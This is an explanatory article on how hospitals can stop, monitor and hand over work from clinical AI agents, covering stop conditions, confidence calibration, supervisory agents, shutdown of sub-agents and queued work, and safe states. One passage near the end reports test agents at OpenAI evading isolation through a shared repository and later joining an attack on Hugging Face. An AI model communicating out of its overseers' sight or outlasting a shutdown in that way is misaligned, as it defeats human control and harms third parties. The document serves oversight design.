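| Conflict between sources | The clinic lists warfarin at 5 mg and the pharmacy lists it at 3 mg | A comparison of the two entries |
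| Patient outside the approved group | The chart of a patient in a blood-pressure program records a pregnancy | A fixed list of exclusions |
| Clinician's override | A doctor reverses the agent's dose change | The record of her edit |
| Pattern across patients | An agent that usually cancels five appointments an hour cancels 60 | A running count for the whole service |

A pattern across patients is the hardest of these to notice when looking at a single case, because each of the 60 cancellations may look reasonable on its own. Dinc and Ardic distinguish checks on a single encounter, such as a search for missing data, from monitoring of the whole operation, which covers abnormal patterns of action and how often clinicians override the agent.

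A hospital also has to decide how much of the agent's work each condition should stop. A missing potassium result should halt one patient's renewal, while a burst of cancellations should halt the agent for everyone. One override by a doctor probably concerns only her patient, but ten in a morning suggest that something is wrong with the agent.

### What the discharge system's conditions miss

Arora and colleagues have their discharge system stop if chart data has been missing for two hours, a system is unavailable, or a clinician overrides the agent. They argue that "keep trying" is a decision about what the system should do, and that leaving that decision unstated often leads to runaway behaviour.

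These conditions apply when the system can't continue or a clinician has already noticed a problem. None of them would stop an agent that makes mistakes while running normally. When the medication agent dropped a penicillin allergy from its summary, the chart was complete, every system was running and no clinician had seen the message.

The conditions also don't cover changes in the patient. If her fever returns at noon, the agents can keep preparing her for discharge at four. Nothing would stop the system if it left the same tablet off 40 patients' medication lists, either. Arora and colleagues say a specification should include an uncertainty threshold, but their discharge example doesn't have one.

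Two hours is also the wrong limit for much of the missing data. It is too long to wait for a potassium result if a drug is due in 30 minutes, and needlessly short for an old letter from another hospital. A better deadline would depend on when somebody needs the information. "System unavailable" is clear when the EHR returns an error message, but less clear when an overnight update has failed, because the EHR may promptly return yesterday's data. Software could catch this by checking the age of the newest entry.

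### What makes a condition meaningful

A stop condition needs to refer to something the agent can observe. If the instruction is "Stop if the patient is deteriorating", the agent has to work out what counts as deterioration. If it is "Stop if her oxygen level is below 92%, or if nobody has measured it since this morning", the agent can check the record, and it will also stop when a recent measurement is missing.

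Something other than the agent's own judgement should check the stopping condition. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* tested a prompt with a checklist of warning signs and a statement that missing an escalation was worse than escalating needlessly. With this prompt, the largest model escalated 68% of the cases that required it, up from 52%. But another model's rate fell from 64% to 52% because it began asking for clarification in cases it had previously escalated.

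The researchers then added fixed rules that searched the text for signs of danger, conflict or missing information and could overrule the model. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24% for all five models. One researcher decided which actions counted as correct and no clinician checked them, so these rates don't measure clinical safety. The rules matched all 30 of the test phrases they were written for but none of the 30 rewordings, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". One rule for a numb arm matched "pharmacy, lot number", which contains the letters "arm" and "numb". Fixed rules are much safer on laboratory values and other structured entries, where autoverification uses them, than on free text.

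A stopping condition also has to take effect before the harm occurs. By the time a nightly report shows that an agent cancelled 60 appointments in an hour, other patients may already have the slots. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferring in time matters more when early errors are irreversible. A check therefore fits best immediately before a step that nobody can undo.

Finally, someone has to be available to receive the case. An agent that stops at six on Friday evening and sends the case to a clinic inbox has met its stopping condition, but the patient may wait until Monday. The condition should name a role that someone is covering at that hour, and a second role to try if no one in the first accepts the case.

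### Stated confidence and accuracy

A "stop when unsure" rule is attractive because it could cover situations nobody foresaw, but it works only if the model's reported confidence is lower when the model is wrong.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested how closely models' stated confidence matches their accuracy on 2,000 medical exam questions from 20 specialties. Six models answered each question and then rated their certainty from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. The gap was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for GPT-4o. Averaged across models, it ranged from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine.

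A six-point calibration gap is respectable, but even a gap of zero wouldn't make confidence a good stop signal. A model that is right in 90% of cases and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 10% of cases in which it should have stopped.

Tests of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones are less encouraging. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o on 237 questions from the Chinese nursing licence exam. The model rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 165 of its 166 correct answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones, so a rule that stopped it below 8 would have caught only four of the 71 errors. In the simulated care episodes, when one right and one wrong decision were picked at random, choosing the one with lower confidence identified the wrong decision 48% to 77% of the time, depending on the model,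 compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers tuned a rule based on confidence alone, the best version never changed what any model did.

A model's confidence may be least informative when a hospital most needs it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that two small models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing their correct answers from incorrect ones on questions requiring several steps of clinical reasoning.

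Models also tend not to stop when they have the option. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), GPT-4.1 could decline to answer but never did, although it got about a quarter of the questions wrong, and about 40% of the altered versions. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) make the same point in their title, *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. The wording of the option also affects how often a model declines. *CLEAR* (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and gave GPT-5.2 a way to decline. GPT-5.2 declined more than half the time when the option was worded as a rejection of the available answers, but only 25% of the time when it was worded as "I don't know".

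Most of these models are small or date from 2025, and today's best models may well do better. Exam questions also differ from clinical work because they supply all the information needed and usually include the right answer.

Some signals are better guides to whether an answer is correct than the model's stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used the probability the model assigned to its answer while generating it. This probability tracked accuracy better than stated confidence in every model tested, though only slightly better in GPT-4o.

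In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had more success by having the model judge the evidence instead. In their simulated consultations, a small model takes a history, orders tests and reaches a diagnosis. The same model then sees only the evidence, without the diagnosis or reasoning, and scores whether it is sufficient to support a diagnosis. The model's diagnosis was right in 84% of 551 acute cases. When software accepted only the half with the highest sufficiency scores, three of roughly 275 accepted diagnoses were wrong, and the other 85 errors went to clinicians. Stated confidence couldn't reliably identify the top half, because more than 60% of cases had a confidence score of exactly 0.95 or 1.0.

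Before using this method, Qiu and colleagues test it on local cases, and they send every case to a clinician unless they can be reasonably sure that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are right. The method failed that test on a mix of specialties, where the model was right less than half the time, and on liver cancer records without imaging. Running the model five times and stopping when the answers disagree can't make the method reliable in such cases, because all five runs may reach the same wrong diagnosis. A hospital would need to repeat the test in each department.

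### The stopping threshold

How sure an agent needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that its next action is wrong, H the harm if it is, and S the cost of stopping, including staff time and the patient's wait. Stopping pays when

p × H > S, or p > S/H

If an error would do 200 times as much harm as stopping, the agent should stop whenever the chance of error exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%. At a 1% chance of error, going ahead does twice as much harm on average as stopping. If an error would do only five times as much harm as stopping, as might be the case for a misdirected reminder, the threshold is 20%.

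If an error does 200 times as much harm as a stop, an agent should stop whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. A model whose stated confidence is nearly always 95% or 100% is too imprecise for a threshold this strict. Even the diagnoses that Qiu and colleagues' software accepted were wrong about 1.1% of the time, so by this threshold the software should have stopped on those cases too.

The formula assumes that the person who receives the case always catches the error. If she catches half of the errors, a stop prevents half as much expected harm, and the threshold rises to 1%. Poor review is therefore a reason to stop less often, but if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the hospital should improve the review or take the task away from the agent.

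The best stopping rule can also depend on how much weight a missed escalation gets relative to an unnecessary one. The fixed rules in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* improved all five models when a missed escalation counted at least three times as much, but made two of the models slightly worse when both errors counted equally. The main analysis used a ratio of five to one, which the researchers say doesn't estimate clinical harm. A hospital has to choose its own ratio for each kind of action.

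### Too many stops

Stopping becomes a bigger problem when an agent stops more often than staff can handle. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day, five of which would go wrong. Its stop conditions catch four of the five but also halt 10% of the sound requests, a rate in the middle of the range for the fixed rules above. At eight minutes per stop, staff would spend nearly 14 hours a day handling about 104 stops.

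If 104 requests stop each day and a nurse who spends all eight hours reviewing them clears 60, 44 are left over. After five days, 220 are waiting, which is almost four days' work. A patient whose request stops on Friday then waits most of a week, and that delay may do more harm than the error the stop was meant to prevent. Reid and colleagues warn that in systems with many agents, oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene.

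The nurse is also likely to become less attentive, because only one stop in 26 involves a real error. The escalations in Utah were much better targeted, since doctors agreed with most of them.

Halving the rate of false stops to 5% would cut the total to about 54 a day, which one nurse could clear. A hospital can also have the agent stop accepting new requests while more than 60 cases are waiting, so that new requests go to staff in the usual way. This doesn't increase the number of nurses, but it keeps the agent from adding to a backlog that nobody is managing.

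### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medicine already has a method for deciding when to stop something that may be harming people. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to patients who had had heart attacks, because the drugs suppress irregular heartbeats that can precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared them with a placebo. In 1989 its monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs, after 7.7% of the patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo. (Flecainide is also one of the two drugs that Utah later removed from its renewal list.)

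The doctors treating these patients could hardly have noticed the pattern, because each saw only a few deaths and didn't know who was taking which drug, and the irregular heartbeats were improving. The board could see it because it had the results from every site, grouped by treatment.

A trial's protocol normally sets in advance when the board will look at the results and how large a difference would justify stopping. Repeated looks make a false alarm more likely. If a board looked five times and used the usual 5% standard each time, a drug with no effect would have about a 14% chance of appearing to have one at some point. Protocols therefore require stronger evidence at early looks.

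An alarm on an agent has the same problem more severely, since software may check the agent every hour. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 71%. Lowering the chance per check to one in 1,000 reduces the daily chance to 2.4%. Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit. A hospital could likewise require less evidence to pause an agent than to give it more to do.

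The board's independence is just as useful. Its members don't run the trial or profit from the drug, whereas the people closest to a hospital's agent are usually the vendor and the manager who championed it. A patient-safety committee with the power to keep the agent switched off would be a reasonable equivalent. But a trial's board may take days to convene, and an agent can send thousands of messages in that time. The software should therefore pause the agent immediately and let the committee decide whether to restart it.

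### Agents that supervise other agents

No fixed list of stopping conditions will cover every case, so some developers want a second agent to watch the first. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, describes automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or escalate to people.

The most ambitious attempt in healthcare is ADVOCATE, a program of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Hughes (2026) reported the awards in September in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*. Three companies will each build an agent that looks after people with heart failure between visits. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, these agents should be able to adjust medications and appointments autonomously. A team at Stanford University will build the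 supervisory agent, which must work for any disease.

In ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the supervisor is meant to receive the patient's messages as well as the heart agent's output. It estimates how urgent the case is, how uncertain the agent's reasoning is, and the risk of acting or doing nothing. Then it lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisor triggers a "hard-stop analysis" and switches the heart agent to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants this to replace the current practice of having clinicians approve outputs in advance.

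ARPA-H describes Stanford's design as having three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The supervisor filters out unusual cases, screens them with fixed rules, and then has an auditing agent research the remaining claims and give reasons that people can inspect. Updoc, one of the three companies, is also building a check into its own heart agent that uses clinician-written rules to compare every proposed action with approved protocols before it takes effect.

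None of this work has produced results yet. The program's manager, cardiologist Haider Warraich, called the supervisor the harder of the two systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

The main objection is that the two agents may fail on the same cases. Suppose a heart agent makes a serious error in 3% of its actions, the limit in the call's second phase. If the supervisor misses 5% of those errors, 0.15% of all actions are serious errors that go uncaught. If it misses half of them because both agents find the same cases difficult, the figure is 1.5%, ten times as high.

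ARPA-H has tried to prevent this. The call requires developers to train the supervisor independently, partly to avoid "AI sycophancy". ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* told organisations bidding for both systems to submit separate, technically independent proposals. But the call also rules out building a new foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath an agent), so both teams must start from existing models and could choose the same one. The agents will also learn from the same health systems' records. If a patient's potassium result is missing from her chart, neither agent can read it, even if their developers trained them differently.

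Stanford's fixed rules should help, because they don't fail in the same way as a language model. The call's performance targets are less reassuring. They require the supervisor to score above 95% at judging the heart agent's accuracy. If that means the share of outputs it classifies correctly, and 3% of outputs contain an error, a supervisor that approved everything would score 97%. A more telling test would be to count how many of the heart agents' serious errors the supervisor stopped. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the program independently.

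## What a stop has to achieve

Halting an agent's software doesn't necessarily halt its effects, whether a fixed rule, a nurse or a supervising agent triggers the stop. Suppose an agent texts patients about which tablets to skip before a colonoscopy. At 2 p.m. a nurse notices that it is naming the wrong tablets, and the hospital shuts it down. The program exits and its dashboard shows "stopped". But that morning the agent had passed 400 texts to a messaging company for delivery at 6 p.m., and the patients still receive them.

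*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees the program exit, but a task that an outside queue has already accepted still runs. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

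Someone with authority must be able to trigger a stop, and it must reach everything the agent has started, as well as the program itself, before the harm occurs. The stop must also leave patients safe and pass unfinished work to a named person. Nobody should restart the agent without stating a reason.

### Who can trigger it

Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back actions that haven't yet gone out, and force a return to manual work. Without these powers, a reviewer can approve actions but can't intervene. The organisation that deploys the agent decides who has these powers, and Wang and colleagues found that this decision affects what people can stop as much as the model does.

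If an agent makes an error at night, a nurse on the ward may see it while the manager who owns the agent is probably asleep. A needless stop causes some delay, but waiting for the manager could expose more patients to the same error. The hospital should therefore let any clinician stop the agent for their own patients or ward. It should limit the hospital-wide stop to staff in a few roles that are always covered, because a mistaken or malicious one could delay care for thousands of patients.

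### Sub-agents, credentials and queued work

When an operator shuts down a coordinating agent, the sub-agents it started can keep running unsupervised. Suppose the coordinating agent in a discharge system confuses two patients, and staff shut it down. A sub-agent it had already started is still phoning clinics to book visits for the wrong patient. That sub-agent reported only to the coordinating agent, so nobody sees its results.

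Reid and colleagues' main control is recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the stop signal to every agent it started. The signal may never go out if the supervising agent crashes, so they also recommend time limits that automatically shut down orphaned agents, and caps on how many sub-agents can run and how many requests they can make. With a 20-minute limit, the calling agent in this example could continue for only ten more minutes.

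The report that a task has stopped can also be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examined the stop commands in three coding agents, reports that Claude Code's command indicated success and removed the task from its list while the underlying process kept running. An engineer who checked the list would not have seen that the process was still running.

Revoking an agent's credentials can make it harmless even if its process is still running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates all those derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Organisations that check credentials would then refuse the agent's requests once they had received news of the revocation, but an insurer that hadn't yet received the news would still accept them.

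The order of the steps matters too. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing AI agents, recommends keeping a record of all the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules. The shutdown software uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access, then checks for anything that could continue or restart. Before it stops the agent, it must disable any task that is set to start when the agent stops responding. For example, a hospital might have a backup agent that takes over when the main one stops responding. If both have the same faulty instructions and the main agent is stopped first, the backup will start and make the same mistakes.

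Zhu and Wang allow three results for the final check: the work has stopped, it hasn't, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. A lack of response from an outside system counts as insufficient evidence, so the hospital should assume that the 400 texts will go out until the messaging company confirms it has deleted them. If no confirmation arrives by five, staff still have an hour to start phoning patients, beginning with those who take the most dangerous drugs.

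### The timing test

A stop prevents the harm from an action only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate < time until the action takes effect

All these times run from the moment the agent acts, so the right-hand side is the undo window. Propagation is the time the stop takes to reach whatever will carry out the action, such as a program, a pharmacist or a pump. The numbers below are illustrative.

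| Action | Detect | Decide | Propagate | Total | Time until effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message held in a queue | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Electronic prescription | 6 hours | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 7 hours | 8 hours, when the patient collects the drug |
| Change to an infusion rate | 2 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | A few seconds |

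The hospital stops the message with 14 minutes to spare. It also stops the prescription, but only because the pharmacist acts on the cancellation within 45 minutes. Before CancelRx, the average was 27 hours, which would make this cancellation more than a day too late.

A faster stop button would hardly help with the prescription, because detection takes six of the seven hours. It would help far more to have a pharmacist review the agent's prescriptions at noon as well as at three.

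No stop can pass the test for the infusion, since the drug starts entering the patient's vein within seconds, but stopping still limits the dose. If the agent sets the pump to ten times the intended rate, the patient receives half an hour's worth of the drug in three minutes. If nobody intervenes for 40 minutes, the patient receives nearly seven hours' worth. To prevent the error, the hospital needs a check before the change, such as a maximum rate programmed into the pump or a nurse's confirmation.

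When a revocation is slow to reach an agent that acts repeatedly, more actions also get through. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) calculates upper limits on the number of further actions for several ways of revoking an agent's access. If an agent sends two messages a second and the revocation takes five seconds to arrive, the agent can send at most ten more. If the hospital instead waits for a ten-minute credential to expire, the agent can send up to 1,200. A credential that the agent must renew after every 20 actions limits it to 20 more, however fast it works.

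Software can apply the timing test automatically. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits the spread of faults between agents, tested on simulated workflows and real smart-home devices. The system chooses among stops by estimating which will arrive before the faulty action takes effect. When the researchers delayed stop commands by four seconds, the system let no faulty actions through after the alarm, while a version that ignored the deadlines let one through in one of 12 runs.

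The system needs prompt records of what each agent has done. In a stress test with up to 63 sites, the central log fell as much as 91 seconds behind, and 21 of the 22 runs had faulty actions after the alarm. A hospital with dozens of agents should test its stop when the system is busiest.

### Safe states

Stopping an agent can injure a patient even when the stop comes in time. Suppose an agent tells a patient to pause her blood thinner before a procedure and is due to tell her when to restart it. If the hospital halts the agent between those two messages, she may go unprotected against clots for days. The safe state for a task is the condition in which halting it does the least harm to the patient, so it depends on how far the task has progressed.

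| Task | Dangerous point to halt | Safe state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a scan | The agent has given up the old slot but not booked a new one | A clerk gets the old slot back or books another the same day |
| Pausing a blood thinner | The patient has stopped taking it and has no restart date | A nurse has the restart date and is responsible for calling her |
| Arranging home oxygen | The discharge is going ahead, but nobody has confirmed delivery | The patient stays on the ward until someone confirms it |
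| Adjusting a dose | The agent has changed the dose and a follow-up blood test is due | A pharmacist reviews the dose and takes over the test |

Design can prevent some of these dangers. If the agent books the new slot before it cancels the old one, stopping it at any point leaves the patient with an appointment.

Automated insulin pumps show how a device can stop adjusting treatment without ending it. Tandem's Control-IQ system changes the insulin rate every five minutes, using a sensor's readings to predict glucose levels over the next half-hour. According to training slides from the US health system Advocate Health (2026), if the pump gets no readings for 20 minutes, it goes back to the rates programmed for that patient. Stopping insulin would be dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours. Continuing at the last automated rate could also be dangerous,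 since the software may have raised it to bring down a high reading.

Other pumps fall back differently. In the SmartGuard system's "Safe Basal" mode, the algorithm still sets a steady insulin rate but no longer adjusts it to glucose readings or gives automatic correction doses, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators. The patient has to enter a blood glucose reading within a set time, or the pump leaves automated mode entirely.

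Engineers call such an arrangement a fallback mode. The US FDA's non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), defines it, according to RegDesk's summary, as the mode a closed-loop device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A closed-loop device measures something in the body and adjusts treatment in response. The draft guidance advised manufacturers to consult IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing these devices, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

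The closest equivalent for an agent that adjusts doses is to return to the last dose a clinician approved, but this can seriously harm the patient. Suppose a doctor set a patient's warfarin at 5 milligrams, and the agent later reduced it to 3 because a new heart drug was strengthening its effect. Going back to 5 could cause a serious bleed. A preset rate is safe only if someone keeps it up to date. For warfarin, the better fallback is probably to keep the current dose for a day and have a pharmacist review it, unless the agent's last change is itself the suspected error.

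### Handing over the work

When a hospital halts an agent, someone has to take over its unfinished tasks. Passing the case to the on-call clinician, as Arora and colleagues propose, works for one patient. But if a stop affects 60 patients, the clinician can't read 60 full case histories before deciding whom to call first.

She needs a list with the most urgent deadlines at the top. An entry might read: "Told on Monday to stop apixaban. Procedure done Wednesday. Restart due tonight. Patient not yet told." The harness should compile the list from its log, not from the agent's own account, and include the name of the person who has accepted each case.

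Hospitals already prepare for the loss of a much larger system, the EHR. Staff typically switch to a read-only copy of the records, printed medication lists and paper order forms, then enter everything into the EHR once it is working again. Larsen, Fong and colleagues, in *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018), searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 about events during such outages. Nearly half of the 76 involved laboratory orders and results. In 35, staff hadn't followed a downtime procedure or didn't have one. These reports can't show how often outages harm patients, since staff report only some of the problems they see, but they suggest that a written plan isn't enough.

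A halted agent is easier to miss than a failed EHR. Staff notice an EHR outage within minutes because their screens stop working, but when an agent that phones patients stops, the ward looks the same and the calls don't happen. The stop should therefore show up where people work, for example as a banner on the scheduling screen that names the person now in charge of the calls.

Staff may also be unable to take over the work when an agent is stopped. Reid and colleagues warn that people who only oversee a task can lose the skills and knowledge to judge it, and recommend keeping a share of cases for people to handle. This would preserve their skills, but there could still be too few staff to do all the work. Suppose a clinic's agent handles 600 scheduling requests a day, each of which would take a clerk eight minutes. Reserving a tenth of them for people keeps one clerk in practice, but handling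 all 600 by hand takes 80 hours, or ten clerks working eight-hour days. If the clinic has kept only two clerks, 480 requests a day go unanswered, and a three-day stop leaves 1,440 waiting.

Keeping ten clerks on standby would use up most of what the clinic saves with the agent. But the clinic can decide beforehand which requests its two clerks will handle during a stop, such as suspected cancer and visits due within 48 hours, and what to tell other patients. It can also test the plan by switching the agent off for a morning every few months. Before hospitals come to depend on an agent, they should know how long they can manage without it. Otherwise, staff may keep a faulty agent running because they fear the backlog.

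### Grounds for restarting

Control-IQ, Tandem Diabetes Care's insulin pump software, can stop background insulin when it predicts low glucose. According to the company's *Restarting Basal Insulin Delivery if Control-IQ Technology Stops it*, delivery resumes when the software predicts that glucose will be above 70 milligrams per decilitre within the next 30 minutes. The pump can restart by itself because a single measurable condition caused the pause.

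Staff rarely have such a simple test for restarting a hospital agent that has sent wrong instructions. They should first find the cause of the errors, correct it, and replay the cases that led to the stop. Restarting without a known cause is sometimes reasonable for low-risk work, but the agent should then get more review than it had before.

A problem can return after a stop if its cause remains. Zhan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used their access to a shared software repository to exchange messages. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but new agents could still communicate through it. Within two days, they had built another message board there, and about 700 of them went on to join an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

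Someone also has to clear the queue before a restart. After a two-day stop, it may contain reminders for appointments that have passed, or a renewal of a drug that a doctor has since discontinued. The agent should check each task against the current record instead of resuming where it left off. It should also get new credentials, so that any surviving copy with the old ones stays locked out. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives NVIDIA's OpenShell as an example of software that issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones.

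### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law will require high-risk AI systems to be able to stop safely. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to override or reverse its output. The provider must build these measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to put in place, or both.

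The requirement doesn't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

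Many hospital agents may never fall under it. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of health uses that Annex III covers, including prioritising patients in emergency departments and assessing eligibility for public healthcare. Managing health insurance claims is outside that category. An agent that changes doses could be covered as a medical device, but one that only moves routine appointments probably wouldn't be covered. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

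Article 14 rightly requires a safe state as well as a halt, but it doesn't define that state, set a time limit, or mention sub-agents and queued work. A vendor could install a button that ends the program promptly and argue that it had complied, even if the 400 texts still went out. The hospital knows what its patients are waiting for, so it is better placed than the vendor to define the safe state for each task, and should put that definition in the contract.

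### Partial stops

If the only stop shuts down every agent in the hospital, staff will hesitate to use it. They need to be able to stop agents from taking one kind of action, working on one ward or handling one class of drugs.

Suppose an agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a day, 40 of them for blood thinners, and a pharmacist finds that it has been ignoring kidney results for those 40. Each renewal takes five minutes by hand, so pharmacists would need a little over three hours a day to take over the blood thinners and 83 hours a day to take over everything. If there are too few pharmacists for that, a full stop would leave hundreds of people waiting for drugs that the agent was renewing correctly.

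Zhan and colleagues measured this trade-off in 42 runs per method. In each run, one agent in a simulated workflow produced faulty output that other agents could read. The first two methods used the built-in controls of A2A, a Google system for connecting agents, and the last two used Airlock.

| What the software stopped | Runs with no faulty action after the alarm | Typical share of sound work kept |
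| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| All work that had used the faulty output | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Selected permissions and tasks, enough to block the faulty actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Stopping only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output and went on to act on it. Airlock did better because it records which agent has read what. In a hospital, then, stopping the medication agent isn't enough if the instructions agent already has its summary.

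The most selective method can let an assistant keep giving wrong answers, which matters more in a hospital than in a smart home. In one test, a bad schedule entered an assistant's memory before the alarm. The selective stop blocked every faulty lamp command, but the researchers had deliberately left answers unprotected, and the assistant gave users about 33 answers based on the bad schedule. The broader method, which paused the assistant, produced no such answers. A wrong answer about medication can injure a patient, so a hospital should block messages to patients along with orders.

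A partial stop also depends on knowing how far the error extends. The pharmacist has found it in blood thinners, but the agent may be ignoring kidney results for other drugs too. Airlock's most selective method handles similar uncertainty by blocking widely at first and lifting blocks only after confirming that the remaining ones contain the fault. The hospital could likewise stop renewals of every drug that depends on kidney function, check a sample from each class, and release the unaffected classes the same afternoon. Zhan and colleagues gave their system a correct alarm in most tests, but a hospital often starts with one odd, unexplained case. The first stop should be wider when staff know less about the cause.

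The best partial stop is often to let the agent keep reading and drafting while the harness blocks its write actions. The agent then prepares each renewal and a pharmacist approves it, which restores confirmation for as long as the problem lasts. This is faster than working by hand, but it is safe only if the pharmacist can get the kidney result from the laboratory system herself. If the agent is ignoring kidney results, its drafts will look complete without them.
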